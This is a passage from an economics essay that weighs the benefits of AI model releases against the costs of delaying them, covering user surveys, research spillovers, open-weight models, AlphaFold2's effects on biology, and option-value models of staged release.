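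Use at work can also lead to double counting. Almost half of the respondents used AI in their jobs, and some of them may have refused $500 because they didn't want to fall behind at work. Part of that value goes to employers and already appears in GDP. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) describes a study of 5,179 customer support agents who resolved 14 percent more issues per hour with an AI assistant. Adding a productivity gain like this to the same workers' consumer surplus could count some of the value twice.

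Other omissions make the total too low. It covers only the US, and respondents may not have thought about the AI built into search engines and customer service. Going without AI for a year might be more than twelve times as bad as going without it for a month. Other choices make the total too high. It leaves out harms to other people, and it counts as a pure gain any product that people use but wish did not exist.

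After several corrections, stevenc81 estimates about $25 billion a year, with a plausible range of $5 billion to $60 billion. At least one correction is misplaced: stevenc81 lowers the estimate because people who lost ChatGPT could turn to web search, colleagues or rival chatbots. But the survey question was about losing all AI tools at once, so rival chatbots weren't available, and respondents could already allow for web search and colleagues when they answered. The correction makes sense only for a question about losing one product, which is the question a company faces when it decides on a release.

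### From every AI tool to one model

Users who lose access to a model but can switch to another lose only the difference in quality. A few years ago, they had little to switch to. *Beyond Code* (2025) examines what happened to software developers when one country banned ChatGPT at a time when they had no other general-purpose chatbot, and so lost most of what such tools could do. By December 2025, business customers could choose from 651 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many companies, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025).

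Consumers also have alternatives, and respondents in the March 2026 survey used an average of 2.6 AI products each. People who used several products didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued it. They suggest that the average user may find the tools easy to substitute for one another.

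Suppose a new model would raise the total value of AI to US consumers by 10 percent. If the current total is $183 billion a year, the model would add $18.3 billion a year, and a three-month delay would cost users $4.6 billion. If the model would add only 1 percent, the same delay would cost $458 million. With a 1 percent gain and a current total of $25 billion instead of $183 billion, the delay would cost about $63 million, less than one-seventieth of the original $4.6 billion.

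The 10 percent figure is an assumption, and it looks high per person. It amounts to about $12 more a month for the average user, slightly more than the median user wanted for giving up all AI tools. A model could add that much only if heavy users gained far more than everyone else.

### Is 10 percent realistic?

The repeated surveys offer a rough check. Between the first survey and March 2026, the average valuation rose by 27 percent, or by perhaps 8 percent if the cap changed. That increase reflects every model released in that period by any company, and whatever users learned about using them. Between March and July 2026 the average fell slightly, even though Anthropic alone released Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in those months. It would therefore be surprising if one typical release added 10 percent. However, the average can understate gains to existing users, because newer users may be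 less enthusiastic and pull it down.

A more direct approach is to let people compare models without knowing which is which. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of AI models side by side, then stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10. They would pay 43 cents a week more for the version they liked best, which the researchers had trained on users' own past ratings, than for the standard version.

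That is about $1.86 a month. If every US user gained that much from a new model, a three-month delay would cost them about $640 million. The premium is only 1.5 percent of the mean WTA of $124.50. But the premium measures willingness to pay, and dividing the WTA figure by seven to make the two comparable raises the share to about 10 percent. Judged against the 43 cents, the assumption can therefore look far too high or about right, depending on a conversion factor that nobody has measured for AI.

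There are also reasons to be cautious about the 43-cent figure. The payments were hypothetical, and the standard version was a small open model, far weaker than the best systems of the time. The two versions differed mainly in style. The preferred version wrote longer answers and flattered users more. Participants rewarded both traits, so part of the premium may be for something that wasn't good for them.

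Sales data avoid the problem of hypothetical answers, though they mostly cover businesses and programmers. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used OpenRouter data to study how customers responded to new models. They adopted good ones quickly, and usage settled within a few weeks. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped sharply while competing models were hardly affected. Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to bring in new demand without taking it from competitors.

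Using data for most of 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that the new Claude model had replaced its predecessor almost one for one. They also found that the total amount of text customers processed almost never jumped above its existing upward trend after a major launch. The exception was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in a popular coding app.

This suggests that if Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of its eventual users would have kept using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The flat totals don't measure how much those users would have lost, because a programmer who switches to a better model may process the same amount of text but get much better code. The totals are evidence against the idea that a large group of people is waiting for the next model before starting to use AI.

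Most customers don't use the best model available. Demirer and colleagues ranked models on an index of test scores. The top model at the end of 2025 scored above 0.7, but ninety percent of usage went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. The models people used averaged 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. A new top model may add nothing for a person who wants a menu translated.

Yet models aren't interchangeable. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar test scores, but had only about a quarter of the usage on OpenRouter in December 2025. Either the tests don't measure some differences that customers care about, or customers stay with closed models for other reasons, such as habit or privacy concerns. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, also finds little connection between a model's price and its usage, with expensive closed models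 keeping the more valuable tasks. This matches the prediction in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* that low-value users move to cheap open models while high-value users stay with premium ones.

Most people would therefore lose little if a top model were delayed, but a minority would lose quite a lot. For US consumers as a whole, 10 percent seems too high for a routine upgrade, although a model that could do something new might reach it. The consumer figure also leaves out the business customers in the sales data, who may lose the most from a delay.

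How much users lose from a delay also depends on who is delayed. If one company waits three months, its customers can use a competitor's newer model in the meantime. If a regulator makes every company wait, users have no newer model to switch to and stay three months behind for as long as the rule lasts, so the small improvements they miss add up. *The Price of Intelligence* attributes the whole fall in quality-adjusted prices to the growing capability of the models on sale, and these prices fall in steps, in the months when new models appear. An estimate based on one company's delay, even if accurate for that company, would therefore understate the losses from a rule that delays every company.

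AI companies could collect better evidence themselves. Demirer and colleagues note that the ideal study would give a random set of users access to a new model and compare them with everyone else, but outside researchers can't do that. A developer running a staged release could choose part of the first group by lottery, then offer both lottery winners and losers real money to give up their access for a month. The difference between the two groups' answers would be an estimate of what the new model adds.

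## Measuring what research passes on to others

Surveys of AI users leave out everyone who benefits without using AI. If a biologist uses a model to work out what a protein does, patients may eventually get a better drug, and most will never know a model was involved. Economists use the term "spillover" for a gain or loss that reaches people other than the producer and the customer.

Knowledge spills over easily because one person's use of it doesn't leave less for anyone else. Engineers have used calculus for centuries without paying for it. Even when a company tries to keep an idea to itself, rivals can study its products and hire its staff. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, list the people who can gain from an invention without paying its full value: its users, its imitators and later inventors who build on it. They also explain that research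 can be worth less to society than to the company doing it, because it may only take customers from a competitor, duplicate someone else's work, or use up the easy ideas and make the next ones more expensive to find.

### How much innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated innovators' share of the gains from innovation, using data on productivity, prices and profits in US industries from 1948 to 2001. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something earns higher profits if it keeps the saving, but competition can force it to pass the saving on through lower prices. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept around 7 percent of the gains at first, and that this share shrank by about 20 percent a year as rivals caught up. Over the life of an innovation, they kept about 2.2 percent, so for each $1 of extra profit, everyone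 else gained about $44.

Generative AI looks broadly similar so far. By Collis and Brynjolfsson's figures for 2024, the main AI companies received only about 7 percent of the combined gain to themselves and their US users, even before paying their costs.

The main weakness of Nordhaus's method is that it infers the split from broad industry data, in which profits also change for reasons unrelated to innovation, such as weaker competition. The 2.2 percent is also only a share of the total gain, so we can't use it alone to estimate how large that gain is. A developer may earn little because its model helps nobody, in which case there are no benefits to pass on. Much of what Nordhaus's innovators passed on was consumer surplus, in the form of lower prices, so adding an estimate based on the 2.2 percent to the $183 billion from the surveys of AI users would count some of the same gains twice.

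### Separating shared knowledge from lost sales

One company's research can help some companies and hurt others. If a chipmaker finds a better way to cool its processors, a manufacturer of car electronics might learn from it, while a rival chipmaker loses sales. A study that mixes these effects will understate how much companies learn from each other's research, because the rivals' losses offset some of the gains.

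Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects using data on US companies. They judged how close two companies' technologies were from the kinds of patents they held, and how directly they competed from the industries in which they made their sales. For each company they then added up the research of all the others, giving more weight to those with similar technology:

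Knowledge pool of company i = Σ (similarity of i and j × research stock of j)

Company j's research stock is what it has built up through years of research spending, and similarity runs from 0 to 1. A company with a similarity of 0.5 and a research stock of $100 million adds $50 million to the pool. Bloom and colleagues built a second pool in the same way for competitors, and tested how each pool was related to a company's market value, patents and productivity.

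Companies in a promising field may all spend more on research and all do well even if they learn nothing from one another, so their shared success doesn't show that one company's research helped the others. One study got around this problem by using changes in federal and state tax breaks, which lead some companies to do more research for reasons unrelated to how promising their field is. It concluded that the total return to society from research was at least twice the return to the company paying for it.

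Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found a wider gap. An extra dollar of research returned 13.6 percent to the company and 57.7 percent to society. But when the researchers relied on the tax changes, the link between shared knowledge and companies' market value was two-thirds weaker, though the link with productivity was about the same.

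The design's main weakness is that it only follows knowledge between US companies that hold patents, so it largely misses ideas that take decades to become useful or that help people in other countries. It is also an awkward fit for AI, where ideas often spread through papers, code and people changing jobs. Still, the distinction between shared knowledge and lost sales is useful for judging a release, because a new chatbot may be very profitable by taking a million subscribers from a competitor without passing on any knowledge.

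### Dividing growth by research spending

Jones and Summers don't try to trace who learned what from whom. They compare the growth of the whole economy with everything it spends on research:

ρ = (g / r) / (x / y)

Here ρ is the benefit from each dollar of research, g is the growth rate of income per person, r is the discount rate (how much less a gain counts for each year it is delayed), and x/y is research spending as a share of national income. The idea is that a year of research costs x/y of income once and makes the economy richer by g in every later year, a gain worth g/r today.

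The US calculation uses growth of 1.8 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and research spending of 2.7 percent of income. The gain is 0.018/0.05, or 36 percent of a year's income. Dividing that by 2.7 percent gives a gain of $13.30 for each $1 spent. The calculation includes the cost of failed projects, and sales that one company takes from another cancel out in the national total.

Its main weakness is that it attributes all growth in income per person to research. Some of that growth may come from workers getting better at their jobs or investment in new machines. Jones and Summers test how much such assumptions matter.

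| Change to the calculation | Benefit per $1 of research |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Discount rate of 7 percent | $9.50 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Added capital per worker counts as a cost | $4.00 |
| Official figures overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year | $21.50 |
| Longer lives count as income | $15.80 to $31.90 |

They settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate and think $10 or even $20 is possible. If half of all growth would have happened without any investment, each figure would halve. Research would still look like a very good use of money, as Bloom and colleagues also found using a quite different method.

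### Writing something once or thousands of times

Open-source software is a natural place to look for spillovers because anyone can use the code for free. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou (2024) tried to estimate its value in *The Value of Open Source Software*. According to The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*, they combined data on the open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code that runs their websites. Rewriting the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, but if every company had to write its own version of each package it used, the total would be $8.8 trillion.

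The second figure is more than 2,000 times the first because it includes the cost of repeating the same work for every user. If a package costs $100,000 to write and 2,000 companies use it, replacing it once costs $100,000, but replacing it separately at each company costs $200 million.

Neither figure measures what the software is worth to its users. Whitacre (2024) objects in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* that without open source, companies wouldn't all write their own copies, because someone would write a package once and sell it. Whitacre points to an appendix in which Hoffmann and colleagues considered that possibility and, by Whitacre's reading, arrived at only $177 million. That looks too low, since it is less than a twentieth of the cost of writing the packages once. Even a correct price would understate the value, because many companies would have paid more. The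 $8.8 trillion overstates it, because a company that had to spend $100,000 on a package might decide to go without it.

For open AI models, a more realistic alternative is to pay for a closed one. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) used OpenRouter data to find customers who had chosen a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on tests. Switching would have saved these customers between $104 million and $146 million in 2025. OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market, and Nagle and Yue scaled the savings up to $24.8 billion for the whole market.

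Customers could have saved that $24.8 billion but didn't. Nagle and Yue also estimated what existing users of open models would have lost by switching to closed ones, and got between $350 million and $1.23 billion. Only this smaller figure measures a benefit that people were already receiving. Some of the larger one may not be available if customers had good reasons for preferring closed models. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic reached 69.1 percent in 2026, compared with about 20 percent in Nagle and Yue's data. Customers may therefore have begun to collect the savings.

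Nagle and Yue count only lower bills and leave out what people learn or build from open models. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, reports that developers had shared more than 160,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 based on Meta's Llama. (Brooks used to run public policy at Stability AI, which makes open models.) Nobody knows how many of these derivatives are useful.

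Developers who publish their weights seem to pay for benefits that go to others, at least at first. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that a model owner's short-term gains cover less than half the immediate cost of openness. They conclude that owners choose openness mainly for longer-term reasons, so it would be wrong to treat the shortfall as a gift.

### What AlphaFold did for biology

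A model can also help other people do research. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare generative AI to the electric dynamo, which led to many other inventions, and to the microscope, which made research itself more productive. A light bulb, by contrast, raises productivity growth only until everyone has one. If AI resembles the microscope, surveys of today's users could miss most of its value. Baily and colleagues find signs of this resemblance, but note that economies have usually taken a long time to adopt such technologies.

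The best evidence comes from AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Finding one shape by experiment can take a laboratory months or years and cost $100,000 or more. By 2022 a public database held over 200 million of AlphaFold2's predictions. Multiplying these two numbers would overstate the database's value, at $20 trillion, because it again assumes that every user would have paid for a replacement. Biologists would never have run 200 million experiments, and the predictions aren't perfect substitutes for them.

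Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, instead looked at what scientists did with AlphaFold2's predictions. AlphaFold2 added little information about proteins whose shapes were already known from experiments, but it supplied a shape for the rest for the first time. After the release, basic research on the proteins without a previously known shape rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the others. They found no similar rise in early drug development over three years, although their data were noisy and drug companies often keep such work private.

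A relative increase doesn't measure how much research AlphaFold2 added overall, because scientists may have moved from one group of proteins to the other. The same caution applies to a finding in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (2026). Mohnen and Gans found that laboratories published 41 percent more experimental structures than expected without AlphaFold2 for proteins it could predict fully and with confidence. Hill and Stein, however, found almost no change in the total number of structures. Both results could be right if laboratories shifted their work toward proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well.

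Researchers disagree about whether this shift is good. Mohnen and Gans found that the extra experiments were mostly follow-ups on proteins with known structures, and that first structures did not increase. They worry that laboratories will neglect unfamiliar proteins, leaving future AI systems with less varied data. In that case AlphaFold2 would have a harmful spillover as well as a helpful one. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, are more optimistic. They tracked 245,396 structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2 came out. They looked at the whole field, whereas Mohnen and Gans compared proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well with those it predicts badly, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

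Practical benefits have been harder to find. Google DeepMind supported a separate assessment, Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science*, which analyzed about 5 million publications, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding*, which discusses the results, describes the effects on patents, clinical articles and disease research as moderate and mixed. It may just be too early to see larger effects, since Jones and Summers cite evidence that basic research can take 20 years to raise productivity in industry. For now, any dollar value assigned to AlphaFold2's medical benefits is a forecast.

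### Failures that never happen

Some research is valuable because it prevents a loss. Computers use digital signatures to check that a message or software update is genuine. HAWK, a proposed signature method, was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

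Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the benefit of finding the flaw is the future damage it prevents. Its value depends on how likely HAWK was to go into wide use with the flaw still undiscovered, and on how much damage would have followed. Suppose the damage would have been $2 billion. If the chance was 5 percent, the discovery was worth $100 million, a thousand times what it cost. If the chance was only 0.1 percent, because human reviewers would almost certainly have caught the flaw in time, the discovery was worth $2 million, still 20 times its cost. No one can check either probability now.

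Anthropic produced this benefit without releasing Mythos Preview to the public, by using the model itself and publishing the result. The discovery is a good argument for building such a model and letting researchers use it, but it is weak evidence of what the public loses if a company restricts access. Wider access might have led to more discoveries like this one, though attackers would have made some of them.

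Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, shows how easily a benefit can be counted too early. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's examination of Anthropic's public list of software flaws found by AI. The list showed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent had a recorded fix.

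Finding a flaw makes users safer only if someone fixes it and they install the update. Attackers also exploit only about 1.4 percent of known flaws, according to a VulnCheck figure cited in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). At that rate, they would have used about 71 of the 5,083 flaws on the list, and about three of the 217 with fixes. The flaws that Glasswing found may be more dangerous than average, and preventing even one serious attack could justify the program. But the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much harm the program has prevented so far.

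### What one release adds

The $5 figure from Jones and Summers is an average over all research, from failed drugs to the computer, so multiplying it by what a company spent on one model may be misleading. Jones and Summers argue that an additional project might do about as well as the average, partly because nobody can predict which projects will succeed. This is a reasonable argument for funding more research, but it is less useful for a release decision, because the company has already built the model and is deciding who can use it and when.

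The harm from delaying a model depends largely on whether other discoveries depend on it. Jones and Summers imagine an economy that stops all innovation for a year and then resumes the same projects. Every later advance arrives a year late, so income in every future year is 1.8 percent lower than it would have been. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the US, that loss is worth about $10.8 trillion today. If only one year's advances arrive late and all later ones arrive on time, people lose 1.8 percent of income for a single year, or $540 billion, which is one-twentieth as much.

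The loss from delaying one model among many would be a tiny fraction of either amount. But a rule that delayed every model could push back a series of later discoveries, which is why people who expect AI to speed up research worry about broad delays.

A rival may also make the same discovery soon afterwards. Suppose a model leads to a discovery worth $1 billion a year forever, or $20 billion today at a 5 percent discount rate. If another laboratory would have made the discovery three to six months later, the model's benefit is only the $250 million to $500 million gained by having it sooner. Three to six months is how long open models took to match the test scores of leading closed ones in Nagle and Yue's data, though matching a test score is easier than repeating a discovery.

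How long the first company's lead lasts can depend on what that company shares. In July 2021, the month in which DeepMind published AlphaFold2, Minkyung Baek and colleagues published a rival system, RoseTTAFold, that was nearly as accurate. *Accurate Prediction of Protein Structures and Interactions Using a Three-Track Neural Network* reports that they had explored ideas related to those DeepMind had presented at a conference the previous year. Biologists would still have had a good substitute if DeepMind had released nothing in July, but it might have taken much longer to arrive if DeepMind had also said nothing at the conference.

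## The value of keeping choices open

A company that holds a model back can still release it later, but it can't recall weights it has already published. Estimates of what users and researchers gain from a model leave out this difference. Economists have two easily confused names for the value of being able to choose later.

### Option value and quasi-option value

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, wrote about national parks, hospitals and urban transit. Many people rarely use these services and can't predict when they will need them, but would pay something to keep them available. An operator funded by user fees doesn't collect that money, so it may close a service worth keeping, and reopening it may be expensive or impossible.

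Economists later defined this option value as the most a person would pay now to keep a possibility open, minus their expected benefit from it. Suppose someone has a 10 percent chance of needing the local hospital next year, and treatment there would be worth $1,000 more to them than it costs. Their expected benefit is $100. If they dislike risk and would pay $120 to keep the hospital open, the option value is $20. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, option value can be negative, and ignoring it doesn't seem to cause major errors.

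Some of Weisbrod's value goes to people who don't use AI yet, and the surveys of AI users leave them out. But a developer that switches off a hosted model can switch it back on as long as it keeps the weights, so the loss is less final than the demolition of a hospital. People who have built their work around one version of a model are the most exposed to this loss. Open weights protect them because anyone who runs a model on their own hardware keeps access to the same version without depending on another organization, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains.

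Quasi-option value is the gain from delaying an irreversible act until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A planner can preserve a wilderness now and still develop it later, but can't undo the development. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry studied a proposed ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

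Analysts made that substitution for a long time, and Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* to having done so too. Fisher shows that quasi-option value, unlike Weisbrod's option value, is never negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. It requires that the decision-maker learns something by waiting and remains free to act on it, so there is no gain from delay if more time won't resolve the uncertainty.

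### A two-period example

Suppose a model gives its users benefits of $10 million in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also causes losses of $60 million in every period of use. Without discounting, the model's expected value is $10 million − (0.1 × $60 million) = $4 million per period.

If the company publishes the weights and can't recall them, the release is worth 4 + 4 = 8. If it waits one period and learns anyway whether the model is harmful, perhaps through laboratory tests, it gets nothing in the first period. In the second, it releases the model only if the model is harmless, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. But if only real use can reveal the harm, the company learns nothing by waiting and releases the model one period late, for an expected value of 4.

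Now suppose the company can withdraw the model after one period, and that use during this period reveals whether the model is harmful. The first period has an expected value of 4. The second has an expected value of 9, because the company keeps the model available only if it is harmless. The total is 13. The table repeats the calculation with a 20 percent chance of harm, at which each period of use has an expected value of −2.

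| Decision | 10% chance of harm | 20% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release irrevocably now | 4 + 4 = 8 | −2 − 2 = −4 |
| Wait, and the truth emerges anyway | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Wait, when only use would reveal the truth | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 (never release) |
| Release now, withdraw if harmful | 4 + 9 = 13 | −2 + 8 = 6 |

At a 10 percent chance of harm, waiting is best only if release is irrevocable and the truth will emerge anyway. Even then it is better by just 1, which is the quasi-option value as the OECD defines it. Fisher measures something slightly different, the value of the information to someone who has already waited:

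E[max(release, withhold)] − max(E[release], E[withhold])

Here E means the expected value, and the options are those for the second period. The first term is 9 because the company will know the truth before choosing. The second is 4 because, without new information, the company would release the model. The information is therefore worth 5, but the company gives up 4 in the first period to get it.

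Being able to withdraw the model is also worth 5, the difference between 13 and 8. There is a 10 percent chance that the model is harmful, in which case withdrawing it avoids a net loss of 50 in the second period.

At a 20 percent chance of harm, the ability to withdraw can justify a release that would otherwise be a mistake. The company expects to lose 2 in the first period, but what it learns is worth more than that. It would do better to wait if it could learn the same thing in a laboratory.

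There is little evidence about how large these values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary benefits right. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the value respondents put on waiting a year to learn more was over 75 percent of the average amount they would pay for the improvements.

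Waiting can do irreversible harm too. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where governments that delay spending keep their money but let the planet warm. For AI, a patient who dies before a useful medical model comes out doesn't benefit from its later release. A fuller version of the example would include such losses in the first period. Irreversibility generally calls for caution, but *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this rule can fail when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

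### Gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and the more capable it is, the greater the damage. Some sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

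Society learns about the risk just by watching. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, no matter how many sectors have switched. A sector should adopt the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. L is the total discounted loss from being stuck.

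In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent a year and η is 50 percent. A sector that adopts the technology immediately therefore has a 0.5 percent chance per year of getting stuck in a disaster. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent and the yearly risk to about 0.2 percent.

The best schedule is very slow. If the new technology's productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, all sectors should have adopted it after about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, this takes almost 60 years. Surprisingly, faster growth delays full adoption, because a faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a short wait loses relatively little of them. The extra delay applies to the dangerous sectors. By the same formula, the safest sectors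 should start sooner with the faster-growing technology, after about 9 years rather than 18.

These dates depend heavily on the inputs. In the model, the two technologies start out equally productive, so waiting loses almost nothing in the early years, and a disaster causes yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output. If AI is already much better than what it replaces, or if the likely damage is smaller, the same equation yields faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. They also note that early adoption might help society learn about misuse, a possibility their main model excludes.

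### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024) takes up that possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" and thinks it works for products such as drugs, which behave much the same in a trial as they do later, but less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A chatbot might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but also give them new ways to learn over the longer term. A laboratory study could easily pick up the first effect and miss the second.

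In Gans's two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of people who use it. Wider adoption therefore brings faster learning, which is a reason to speed up adoption if it is reversible. With the benefits and losses from the table, a release that can be withdrawn is worthwhile up to a 28.6 percent chance of harm. The limit would be 16.7 percent if nobody could learn from use.

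When adoption is irreversible, both optimists and pessimists have reason to start with a partial release. With a 10 percent chance of harm, the best plan is to start with 90 percent of users, but this is worth 8.05, only slightly more than the 8 from releasing to everyone. With an 18 percent chance, an irrevocable release to everyone would lose 1.6 on average, while starting with about 46 percent of users would gain about 1.1. Starting small gives society a chance to discover any harm while more than half of users can still avoid it.

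Gans's model has only two periods and assumes perfectly clear warnings, so these percentages are illustrations rather than advice. But researchers can investigate the point on which Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman, which is how much a developer would learn about each kind of harm from six more months of testing compared with six months of use.

### Testing on some users first

OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, has said that AI's risks are real and that the only appropriate way to deal with them is "to ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) quote him in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and ask how widely a developer should ship while it is still learning. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or beta test it with a limited group first, then decide whether to release it fully or withdraw it.

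The chance that a test produces useful information is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of testers, κ is the number needed to be certain of learning something, and α is between 0 and 1. Each extra tester therefore raises the chance by less than the last. If κ is 1 million and α is 0.5, a test with 250,000 people has a 50 percent chance of producing useful information, and quadrupling its size only doubles that chance.

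Suppose also that each tester causes an expected net loss of $10, and that the information would be worth 10 cents to each of 100 million eventual users, or $10 million in all. A test with 250,000 people costs $2.5 million and produces information worth an expected $5 million, for a net gain of $2.5 million. With 1 million testers, both figures are $10 million, so there is no net gain. Under these assumptions, 250,000 is the best number of testers. But if a system's expected benefits already exceed its expected harms, under the model it is best to release it to everyone at once.

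Unregulated developers in the model release some systems to everyone when they should test them first, test others on too many people, and keep some on the market that they should withdraw. They do this because they bear only part of the harm and are more optimistic than everyone else. Charging them for the damage doesn't fully solve the problem, since an optimistic developer expects to owe little. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator limit the size of the test, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results.

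This is a good case for staged release, but it can't show whether regulators undercount benefits. Guerreiro and colleagues measure social welfare using the regulator's beliefs about risk, and they assume that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. A regulator who exaggerated the danger would therefore still look right in the model. They also model irreversible release by removing the second period, so the rule becomes to release whenever expected benefits exceed expected harms. In the two-period example, that rule would approve an irreversible release worth 8 even when waiting is worth 9.

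A mandatory delay can also change what developers do before it begins. In Qi's preliminary paper *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), two companies race to release first and must stop improving their models during a compulsory waiting period. They respond by submitting unfinished models earlier, so the public gets worse ones. This result disappears if developers can keep working during the wait. A minimum standard does better in Qi's model because companies can't meet it by submitting early. Qi assumes that better models are safer, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that more capable ones can do more damage.

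### Open weights and hosted models

An open-weight release is nearly irrevocable. It can also make it harder to learn from the model's use, since, as Solaiman and colleagues note, developers can't easily monitor models that people run on their own machines. Outside researchers can examine the weights and find problems the developer missed, but the developer can't recall the model in response.

A developer also cannot publish weights to only 46 percent of users, because anyone who has a copy can pass it on. A developer that wants to start small has to host the model first and publish the weights later. In the example with a 10 percent chance of harm, hosting for one period and then publishing only if the model is harmless is worth 13, compared with 8 for publishing immediately. Hosting first would delay any extra benefits of open weights, such as research and customization. Publishing immediately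 would be better only if those extra benefits were worth more than about 4.5 per period, nearly half the model's basic benefit of 10.

That comparison assumes that a period of hosting reveals everything. It may not, because people who download a model can retrain it or remove its safeguards, which the developer won't have seen on its own servers. Hosting first is therefore most useful for discovering harms that don't require having the weights.

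Releasing a hosted model isn't completely reversible either. A company can switch the model off, but it can't return money that a fraudster has already stolen or undo a catastrophe. It also has to notice the harm and be willing to give up the revenue. In the example with a 10 percent chance of harm, releasing a hosted model is still better than waiting to learn whether it is harmful if the company would withdraw a harmful model at least 20 percent of the time. With a 20 percent chance of harm, releasing isn't better than waiting even if the company would always withdraw a harmful model.

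How much developers learn from a staged release also depends on who gets access first. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, as a real case of beta testing. But Anthropic chose organizations that wanted to defend software, and their behavior reveals little about what criminals would do with the same model. A trial with trusted partners is better for finding accidental failures and useful applications than for measuring misuse.

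### Uses nobody has thought of

An appraisal at release can only value the uses that somebody has thought to list, so it values any use discovered later at zero. This could be a large omission, since a general-purpose model goes to millions of people with problems its developer has never heard of. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration argues in *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* that openness increases the number of new uses because it lets more people apply their creativity to a model.

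The same people will also think of new ways to cause harm. The NTIA gives the example of deepfakes, which are a problem when a foreign agent uses them to disrupt an election, and a bigger one when schoolchildren everywhere can make fake videos of their classmates. It also notes that early supporters of the World Wide Web expected it to bring people together and didn't foresee that it could make them lonely. Technical tests can measure a model's capabilities, but they can't predict everything people will do with it.

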